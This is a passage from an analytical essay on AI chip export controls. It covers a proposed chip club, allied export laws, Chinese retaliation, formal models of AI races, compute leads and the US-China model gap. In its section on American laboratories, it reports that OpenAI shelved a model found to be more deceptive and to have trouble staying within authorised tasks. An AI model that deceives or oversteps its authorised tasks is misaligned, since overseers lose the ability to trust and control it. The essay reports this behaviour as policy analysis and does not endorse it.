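Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make smuggling easier to detect. The original bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that every export-controlled AI chip be equipped with location verification before it leaves the country. Licensed exporters would have to tell the department promptly if they learned that a chip had moved, gone to a different user or been tampered with. Officials would also study stronger security features for later chips. The Korea Times reports that Congress was still considering new chip controls when Huang testified, and the bill had not become law.

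The bill would create part of what a chip club needs. Officials could build a registry from the location reports, and chips with a working location check would be much easier to bring under an international agreement. But the bill would certify only where a chip is, not who is using it or for what. The November rule partly addresses the rental problem. Neither measure imposes requirements on AI developers, and chips that stay in the United States would need no check.

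*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ten methods that governments could introduce within about a year to check on exported chips. It rates timing-based location checks as highly effective and not invasive, but they reveal little while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse. Data centre inspections are also highly effective, but they cost much more, and people can deceive the inspectors, as prosecutors say the Supermicro defendants did.

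Avellar and Grunewald would let independent auditors do much of the work, because the Commerce Department's export bureau has a small budget and outdated technology. No system exists for accrediting such auditors. Avellar and Grunewald also point out that the same methods could later help to monitor an international AI agreement. That seems right, provided the auditors answer to somebody other than the United States once the agreement begins, because China would be very unlikely to accept auditors accredited by an American agency.

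### What the allies' laws allow

The club would also need the governments of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to keep certain goods from China. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, which describes the law as of early 2025, finds that these governments can already restrict particular goods. The Netherlands used an article of the EU's export control regulation in 2023 to require licences for chip-making machines, and Japan used a 1949 law to do the same for 23 types of equipment.

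They lack most of the other American powers. None has an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States controls goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The EU has no list of companies to which its exporters may not sell, so its governments would have to use sanctions law. Japan's list covers only buyers connected with weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. Only Taiwan restricts sales of advanced chips to China as a whole, and only to some extent.

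Companies can easily avoid an export control that covers goods but not subsidiaries. In 2019 Japan required licences for exports of several chip-making chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals in South Korea, which was legal. If a club relied on national laws like this, a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker could supply China from a factory in a third country.

Governments could fix this by passing new laws, as they did for the Kimberley Process. Each member of a chip club would need the power to refuse exports to any uncertified country, rules covering its companies' foreign subsidiaries, and controls on repair work and cloud computing as well as goods. The four governments' existing laws differ, and so does the amount of business each could lose.

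| Member | Relevant powers | Main gap | Business with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Licences for listed machines, under EU law | No list of barred buyers | 36% of ASML's sales in 2024 |
| Japan | Licences for listed equipment | Buyer list limited to weapons and military uses | About 40% of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025 |
| South Korea | Licences for listed goods, and a law against leaking industrial technology | Relied on American rules to stop HBM sales | About a third of chip exports in 2024, plus Samsung and SK hynix factories in China |
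| Taiwan | Some limits on China as a whole and, since June 2025, on Huawei and SMIC | No equivalent of the American rule on foreign-made goods | 11% of TSMC's sales in 2024 |

The last column shows total business, most of which a narrow club would not affect. American companies sell most of the finished AI chips, so banning only those would cost the allies fairly little. But to slow China's own production, members would also have to withhold lithography machines and HBM, and the allies would bear most of that cost. ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose sales so that American AI companies, among others, could stay ahead.

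CSIS concludes that allies have done less than the United States partly because they lack legal powers and partly because they have been less willing. Japan and the Netherlands announced their controls in March 2023 but did not enforce them until July and September. In June and July, China imported $5 billion of chip-making equipment, most of it from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Samsung similarly rushed to ship HBM in December 2024. A club that announced its rules long before enforcing them would give China the same chance to buy before they took effect.

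For now, the United States can fill many of these gaps by applying its own law abroad, as it did with South Korean memory chips. That works only while Washington wants the trade closed. If it reversed its policy, as it did over the H20, a club that relied on American law would have little left to keep the other members from selling to China.

### What China can do in return

China has prepared to retaliate. According to CSIS, it has passed at least five laws since 2020 that expand its economic powers, including copies of several American export controls. When the Netherlands was moving towards controls on ASML's machines, China's ambassador warned that his country "won't just swallow this".

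Rare earths are the clearest example. They are 17 metals, some of which go into strong magnets for electric motors, missiles and chip-making machines. China mines about 70% of the world's supply and refines about 90%. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets that contain them. The rule applied to every country, including those that had not raised tariffs. In May, China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its cars in Japan.

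Magnets are a strong weapon because they cost little compared with the products that need them. As an invented example, if a $30,000 car contains $100 worth of magnets, a factory that makes 1,000 cars a day would lose $30 million of output a day without them, while the Chinese supplier would lose only $100,000 in daily sales.

In October 2025 China announced a much broader system of export controls that borrowed from the American one. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. Officials would have decided case by case whether to allow supplies for making advanced chips. Within weeks, Trump and Xi agreed on a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States did the same with a new rule that had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by listed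 firms. China had therefore used its export controls to get the United States to relax one of its own, and the members of a chip club would have to fear the same pressure.

Retaliation could also break up the four-member club in the earlier example. The largest member gained $50 billion a year by staying and $15 billion by leaving, so an outsider would have to inflict more than $35 billion a year of damage to drive it out of the full club. But if one small member had already left, the largest would gain only $5 billion a year more by staying than by leaving. Retaliation that cost it more than $5 billion a year would then drive it out, and the others would leave too.

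China's threat to cut off rare earths weakens with use, just as the threat to cut off chips does. Japan got about 90% of its rare earths from China in 2010, when China stopped shipments during a dispute over islands. Japan then paid for mining and refining elsewhere, and its dependence fell to about 60% over the next decade. The reduction was substantial but slow, and Japanese carmakers were still exposed in 2025. Members of a chip club could shorten the process by building shared stockpiles before they closed the trade and agreeing to compensate any member that China singled out.

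### Pax Silica and WAICO

A coalition that might do some of this already exists. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Netherlands and Taiwan, both essential to a chip club, were not among these seven founders. The Atlantic Council counts eleven initial signatories, presumably including states that signed soon after the launch. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

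In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories "encourage", "support" and "seek" various kinds of cooperation on chips, minerals, energy and data centres. They also "endeavor" to give "trusted partners" access to AI technology, but do not define a trusted partner or explain how a state could become one. The declaration does not establish a chip club. It contains no AI safety rule, no certification of states or chips, and no ban on trade with outsiders, and it does not mention China.

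The passage closest to an export control concerns cooperation "on the enforcement of our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies". The word "respective" leaves each government with its own policy, so a signatory could sell China any machine its own law permits without breaking the declaration. Signing also doesn't guarantee access to chips. Singapore was a founder, and eleven months later the United States put it on the list of countries that need licences because of the risk of diversion.

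Still, the declaration would help a chip club. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", and they name minerals refining among the areas for joint work. If they succeed, China's rare-earth controls will do less damage, so members will find it easier to refuse to sell China machines and memory.

China has its own grouping, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. A month later it had 38 signatories. At the summit accompanying the signing, Xi Jinping said that no single country should monopolise AI. China has also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, according to Chinese state media.

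American officials responded with the draft letter that would make countries choose between the two. It was addressed to the 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI opportunities in June. The Next Web's *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* quotes the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft doesn't name China or WAICO, but an American official told reporters it was hard to see how a trusted partner could also join an initiative China had designed. As of mid-August, the State Department had not sent the letter.

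Kazakhstan was then the only country in both groupings. It is a significant source of critical minerals, which helps to explain why each side wants it. If Washington forced a choice and Kazakhstan chose China, Pax Silica would lose one of the suppliers it needs in order to depend less on Chinese minerals.

### When the outsider can start its own club

Making countries choose between the club and China's organisation can close the club, but it can also shrink it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten countries would follow the club's chip rules if they could also belong to China's organisation. Seven value American chips more than what China offers, and three value China's offer more. If the club makes them choose, it keeps seven members with no ties to the rival and loses three that would have let its inspectors in. If two of those three have large data centres, the club may end up with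 more leakage than before. The Kimberley Process never faced this problem when it excluded the Republic of Congo or Venezuela, because neither could offer other countries an alternative to the legal diamond market. Russia could have offered one, and the other participants never tried to expel it.

China can currently offer other countries a huge market, most of the world's refined rare earths, and popular AI models that anyone can download. Alibaba's Qwen family alone passed three billion downloads in six months, according to The Next Web. But China has few AI chips to spare. A country that joined WAICO and lost access to Nvidia's chips could download Chinese models but would struggle to find enough hardware to run them.

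That gives the founders of a chip club some time. As long as China has no chips to export, most countries with AI ambitions have good reason to accept the club's rules, even if they also belong to WAICO. The founders would do better to let them belong to both, on condition that they keep controlled chips and computing time from uncertified users. Kazakhstan, for example, could keep attending WAICO meetings in Shanghai while inspectors count the chips in its data centres.

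## What excluding China does to an AI race

Supporters and critics of exclusion both fear a race in which developers cut safety work to avoid losing. Supporters argue that keeping chips from China lengthens the American lead and so gives American developers time to be careful, the "buffer" that Amodei wanted democracies to use. Critics answer that if China is excluded, it can expect nothing from an American victory, so it will conclude that it must race and will lose its reason to cooperate.

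People who favour racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing also makes the rival more likely to race, so a country that speeds up to stay ahead may end up with a faster rival. Both effects could be real, and two formal models help show when each would be larger.

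### Why close rivals cut more corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simpler model. Each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

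A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, in three cases that differ in what the teams know about capability. The risks below are for μ = 1 and e = 1.

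| What each team knows | Safety level in equilibrium (at most 1) | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e for the top team, where Δ is its lead over the second | 67% | 83% |

In the first case, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has made a disaster more likely by ε, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en).

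The third case is the most relevant to exclusion. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second team is less capable by Δ, so it can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, and winning is then worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e). The second team will not undercut the leader if s − Δ is at most s(1 − e), or equivalently if s is at most Δ/e. If the leader chose a higher s, the second team would undercut it, so a leader with a close rival has little room for caution.

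With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the top team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If exclusion raised the lead to 0.3 and changed nothing else, the risk would fall to 25%. But if it also doubled enmity to 0.8, the risk would rise to about 63%. In this model, exclusion makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger percentage than it increases enmity.

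This makes it more important that the club is open to China. If China could get chips and a share of the benefits by complying with the club's rules, an American success would be less bad for it, and e would be lower. An export-control bloc might produce the same lead with a much higher e.

The effect of exclusion also appears limited in this model, because Δ is the gap between the top two teams and both are American in 2026. In early December, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google filled the top ten places in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Pushing China further down that ranking would not widen the leading laboratory's lead over the second.

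A race under a chip club would differ from the model in several ways. The club's members could set a minimum safety level for their own developers, whereas each team in the model chooses freely. Rivals would also learn from the club's registry how much compute each has. Armstrong and colleagues find that such information usually makes a race more dangerous, since teams that discover they are close cut their precautions, although inspectors who found a wide gap could reassure the leader. Finally, the model ends when the first AI is built, but in reality a Chinese developer could still cause a disaster a year after a careful American one had finished.

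### When the trailing side gambles

In the first model, a longer lead always helps if enmity stays the same. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a longer lead can do harm when the trailing state is able to use a technology before understanding it.

The model has two states, each at knowledge level 1, 2 or 3. In every round, a state below level 3 has some chance of moving up one level. It can deploy the most powerful AI it knows how to build, deploy a weaker one it understands better, or wait. At level 3 the technology is safe. Below that, the most powerful version is the most likely both to win and to cause a disaster. The payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing, and −1 for both states if there is a disaster, where e is always less than 1.

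A simplified version shows the trailing state's choice. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits, so that waiting costs it e. If it deploys now, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d. It should gamble when

e(w + d) > d.

Let d be 11%, a value from one of Stafford and colleagues' examples. If the state is so far behind that w is only 1%, it should gamble only if e is above 0.92. That threshold falls to 0.55 if w is 9%, and to 0.22 if w is 39%.

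The full model gives a similar pattern. A state that is hopelessly behind, or that does not much mind losing, holds back. If it catches up, the risk rises because it becomes willing to compete. But if enmity is high and the trailing state has a fair chance of winning, it takes the risk of competing even from behind. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the state can get the same performance from a version it understands better. The leader may also take more risks, hoping to win before the other side causes a disaster.

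Exclusion would lower w, which discourages gambling, but would probably also raise e, which encourages it. The worst result would be a partial exclusion that left China unable to win by being careful but still able to win by being reckless, and a leaky club could easily produce that. Stafford and colleagues caution against treating their results as advice to widen or narrow the gap between great powers, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

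They also find that better safety research can backfire. In their example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Above about 20%, neither deploys anything while one state is ahead. A club that shared a partial fix, cutting the risk from 21% to 16%, might therefore persuade both to deploy. This is less of a worry with higher enmity, because the states may already be deploying their riskiest versions.

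China has responded to the chip controls by spending more, but the trailing state in this model cannot do so because the pace of research is fixed. To capture the critics' whole argument, the model would need a further step in which exclusion first sets China back and then speeds it up.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of catastrophe need not restrain an AI race. In its model, players deploy early if winning brings a large enough advantage, however large the shared disaster would be. This could happen, for example, if a rival would deploy anyway and was just as likely to cause the disaster. The risk would then be the same whichever player deployed first, so only the prize for winning would affect the decision. A club could weaken the incentive to deploy early by sharing the prize, but a club that existed to win the prize would strengthen that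 incentive.

### How long a lead in compute lasts

Neither model measures a lead in months. A rough calculation can, using effective compute, which is the amount of physical compute multiplied by the improvement in algorithms. Suppose the leader has R times as much as its rival, and both sides' effective compute grows g-fold a year. The rival reaches the leader's present level after L years, when g to the power L equals R, so

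L = ln R / ln g.

World AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better algorithms add roughly another threefold, so g is about 10.

The right value of R is less clear. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts R at about 10 for the gap between a frontier company and a typical Chinese one. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Huxiu puts the figure at more than 36 for one American laboratory against DeepSeek.

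| What is compared | R | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022, United States against China | 7 | 10 months |
| A frontier company against a typical Chinese one | 10 | 12 months |
| Nvidia's 2026 output against that of all Chinese chipmakers | 21 | 16 months |
| One American laboratory against DeepSeek | 36 | 19 months |

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of R adds only about three and a half months to the lead, so a club could lengthen the lead substantially only by making China's shortage much worse. Faster progress also shortens the lead in months. If g rose to 30 for both sides, an R of 10 would give a lead of eight months instead of twelve, although each month would bring more progress.

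The formula assumes that both sides grow at the same rate. That may stop being true as AI does more of the research, because a company with more compute can run more AI researchers. If the leader's effective compute grew 20-fold a year and the rival's 10-fold, R would double every year, and exclusion would matter more than the table suggests.

### The measured gap in 2026

The best Chinese models are closer to the frontier than the compute figures imply. In June, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests AI models, rates it about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), so it was six months behind. It was about four months behind in offensive cyber tasks. In the spring, CAISI had put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI finds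 an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Other measures make the gap look very small. Stanford HAI found that it had "closed almost completely". Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3% for October. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the Arena text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

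Then in December Huxiu reported a gap of 18 points on the Artificial Analysis index between Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65, and MiniMax-M4, the best Chinese model, which scored 47. The gap had been 4 points in January. Part of the increase probably comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks for AI agents. But the last 6 points came from new models, which raised the best American score by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1 in little more than a month.

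These results conflict less than they seem to, because easy or familiar tests hide differences between strong models. On a well-known set of science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 95%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, the scores were 42% and 78%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) likewise found that Kimi K3 performed well below the frontier. A lag of six to nine months is therefore a better guide to how far Chinese models trail than a gap of a few per cent.

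A month of lag may also mean a larger gap in capability than it used to. Epoch AI finds that since January the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the frontier by four months and 8 points on its index. At the earlier trend Epoch AI measured, 14 points a year, the frontier would have taken about seven months to gain 8 points.

### Why the gap is smaller than the compute suggests

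If g is 10, a seven-month lead corresponds to an R of about 4. Chinese developers are therefore doing as well as if American developers had four times as much compute as they do, but the actual ratio is closer to ten. They must be making up the remaining factor of about 2.6 in some other way.

Chinese companies have some hardware that the comparison misses or that a club could not take back, such as older chips and chips rented abroad. They also learn from published work. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months.

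The largest saving probably comes from distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI guesses, on patchy evidence, that distillation can cut compute needs several-fold, but not tenfold. That alone could cover the missing 2.6. Distillation may also leave weak spots, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a reason for Kimi K3's poor cyber results.

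All these comparisons use released models, so they leave out any that American laboratories are holding back. The true lead could be longer than seven months.

A chip club could reduce smuggling and renting, but it would not stop Chinese developers from reading papers or collecting a model's answers. The next table is based on the assumptions that copying continues to save them a factor of 2.6 and that, under free trade, China would get 20% of Nvidia's output and the United States 70%.

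| China's access to chips | R | Lead after allowing for copying |
|---|---|---|
| Free purchase | 3.5 | Under 2 months |
| Conditions in 2026 | 10 | 7 months |
| Only chips made in China | 21 | 11 months |

On these figures, a perfectly enforced club would extend the lead by about four months compared with today's controls, and by more than nine compared with free trade. The supporters' case against unrestricted sales is therefore much stronger than their case for going beyond existing controls. Smuggling would reduce the gain, and old chips would delay it for a year or two.

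### Whether American laboratories spend the lead on caution

Supporters can point to one clear case of restraint. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A company with a Chinese rival one week behind might not have dared to shelve the model. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision shortened the lead by weeks rather than months.

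Anthropic seems to have used its position to speed up. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence, saying it could accelerate other developers.

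This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's idea of a buffer, since research at his own company, Anthropic, was accelerating while the chip controls were in force. It does not show that Anthropic neglected safety, because the company could do more safety work and still move faster, and admitting an outside evaluator is itself a precaution.

One explanation, from the first race model, is that each American laboratory mainly fears the others, which may be only weeks behind. No company can therefore use a lead over China to slow down unless the others slow down too.

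Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something like that on 30 November. According to The Next Web, they want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing their safeguards are adequate. They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers could easily game the measure. No limit is in force yet.

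If American companies stopped at a limit, they could wait there until a Chinese developer reached it. On the earlier figures, that would take seven months now, or eleven if the club let no chips leak to China. It might take somewhat longer, because Chinese developers would have no newer American models to copy. Once a Chinese developer reached the limit, the Americans would have to give it up or get China to accept it too. Exclusion can therefore give time for a pause, but the pause could not last much more than a year without China's agreement.

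### Sabotage as deterrence

A lead long enough to be useful might also frighten China into trying to end it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, make this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI projects if it sees that the rival is close to dominance through AI. The state could begin with spying, move on to cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and as a last resort attack data centres with missiles. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

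Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this threat could keep the peace by discouraging any state from trying to win outright. They also want tight control of AI chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors, so they see chip security and deterrence as compatible. But a chip club aimed at China would further strain the standoff. A state that can buy chips can respond to a rival's progress by trying to catch up or by sabotage. Excluding it from the chip trade makes catching up harder, which makes sabotage relatively more attractive.

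This kind of deterrence is also less stable than nuclear deterrence. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but nobody has agreed how much AI progress would justify an attack, and a state might not be able to tell from outside how far a rival had got. It could attack too early, or believe it had been attacked when a training run failed by accident. The United States could spread its training over many sites and keep copies of its models, so a small attack might achieve little and a large one might start a war. Inspections could reduce this uncertainty, but a club that excluded China would have no Chinese inspectors.

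### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, where TSMC has its most important factories, as its territory. If Chinese AI companies can buy TSMC's AI chips, a war that stopped the factories would hurt them as well as their American rivals. If they cannot, most of the damage to AI development would fall on the club's members.

At the end of 2025, China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, and the United States had about seven times as much. If supplies from Taiwan had stopped then, and Chinese factories had made 1.1 million H100-equivalents over the following year, the American advantage would have fallen to about four and a half times. A blockade of Taiwan could therefore narrow the gap more than years of Chinese investment in lithography.

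There are strong reasons to doubt that China would start a war over this. Chinese companies still buy many ordinary chips from TSMC, a war would cut Chinese chipmakers off from foreign parts and repairs, and the fighting and sanctions could hurt China far more than winning an AI race would help it. China could not expect to capture working factories, since they depend on Dutch machines, Japanese materials and Taiwanese engineers. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than its interest in AI. Exclusion would remove one of many reasons for restraint, though that reason would matter more if governments came to believe that AI decides which country is more powerful.

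### Whether a weaker rival has more reason to negotiate

Critics also expect exclusion to end the talks through which the two countries could agree on limits. China has suspended talks over other disputes, as in July 2024, when it halted nuclear arms control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. But the chip controls have not prevented talks so far. In November 2024, two years after the controls began, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the two governments set up their AI dialogue in 2026 while the controls continued. Neither side, however, has accepted a limit on its own AI development.

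Supporters go further and argue that a rival that expects to lose has more reason to negotiate, because a limit on both sides would save it from defeat. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the trailing state gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can hold without outside enforcement if each side would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. But when the prize for being first is high, it works only if the gap between the two states is moderate. A trailing state very close to the leader may prefer to try to win, while one very far behind has little to offer.

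The Cold War provides examples of both outcomes. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, but it would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused to accept an inferior position and tested its own bomb three years later. In 1967 Soviet leaders also rejected limits on missile defences. They became more interested after the US Senate narrowly approved an American system in 1969, and the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defences in 1972. Many American officials concluded that the Soviet Union agreed because it feared American technology, but by then it had also nearly caught up in missiles, which made equal limits easier to accept.

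China's lag of six to nine months could leave room for a bargain, because China is too far behind to count on winning but close enough that the United States has to care what it does. A club that lengthened the US lead might make Beijing more willing to negotiate and Washington less willing. Washington already shows little interest, as Kratsios's warning against "global governance" suggests.

Excluding China does let the United States offer its best chips in return for inspections and a limit on training, which it couldn't do if it already sold them to China freely.
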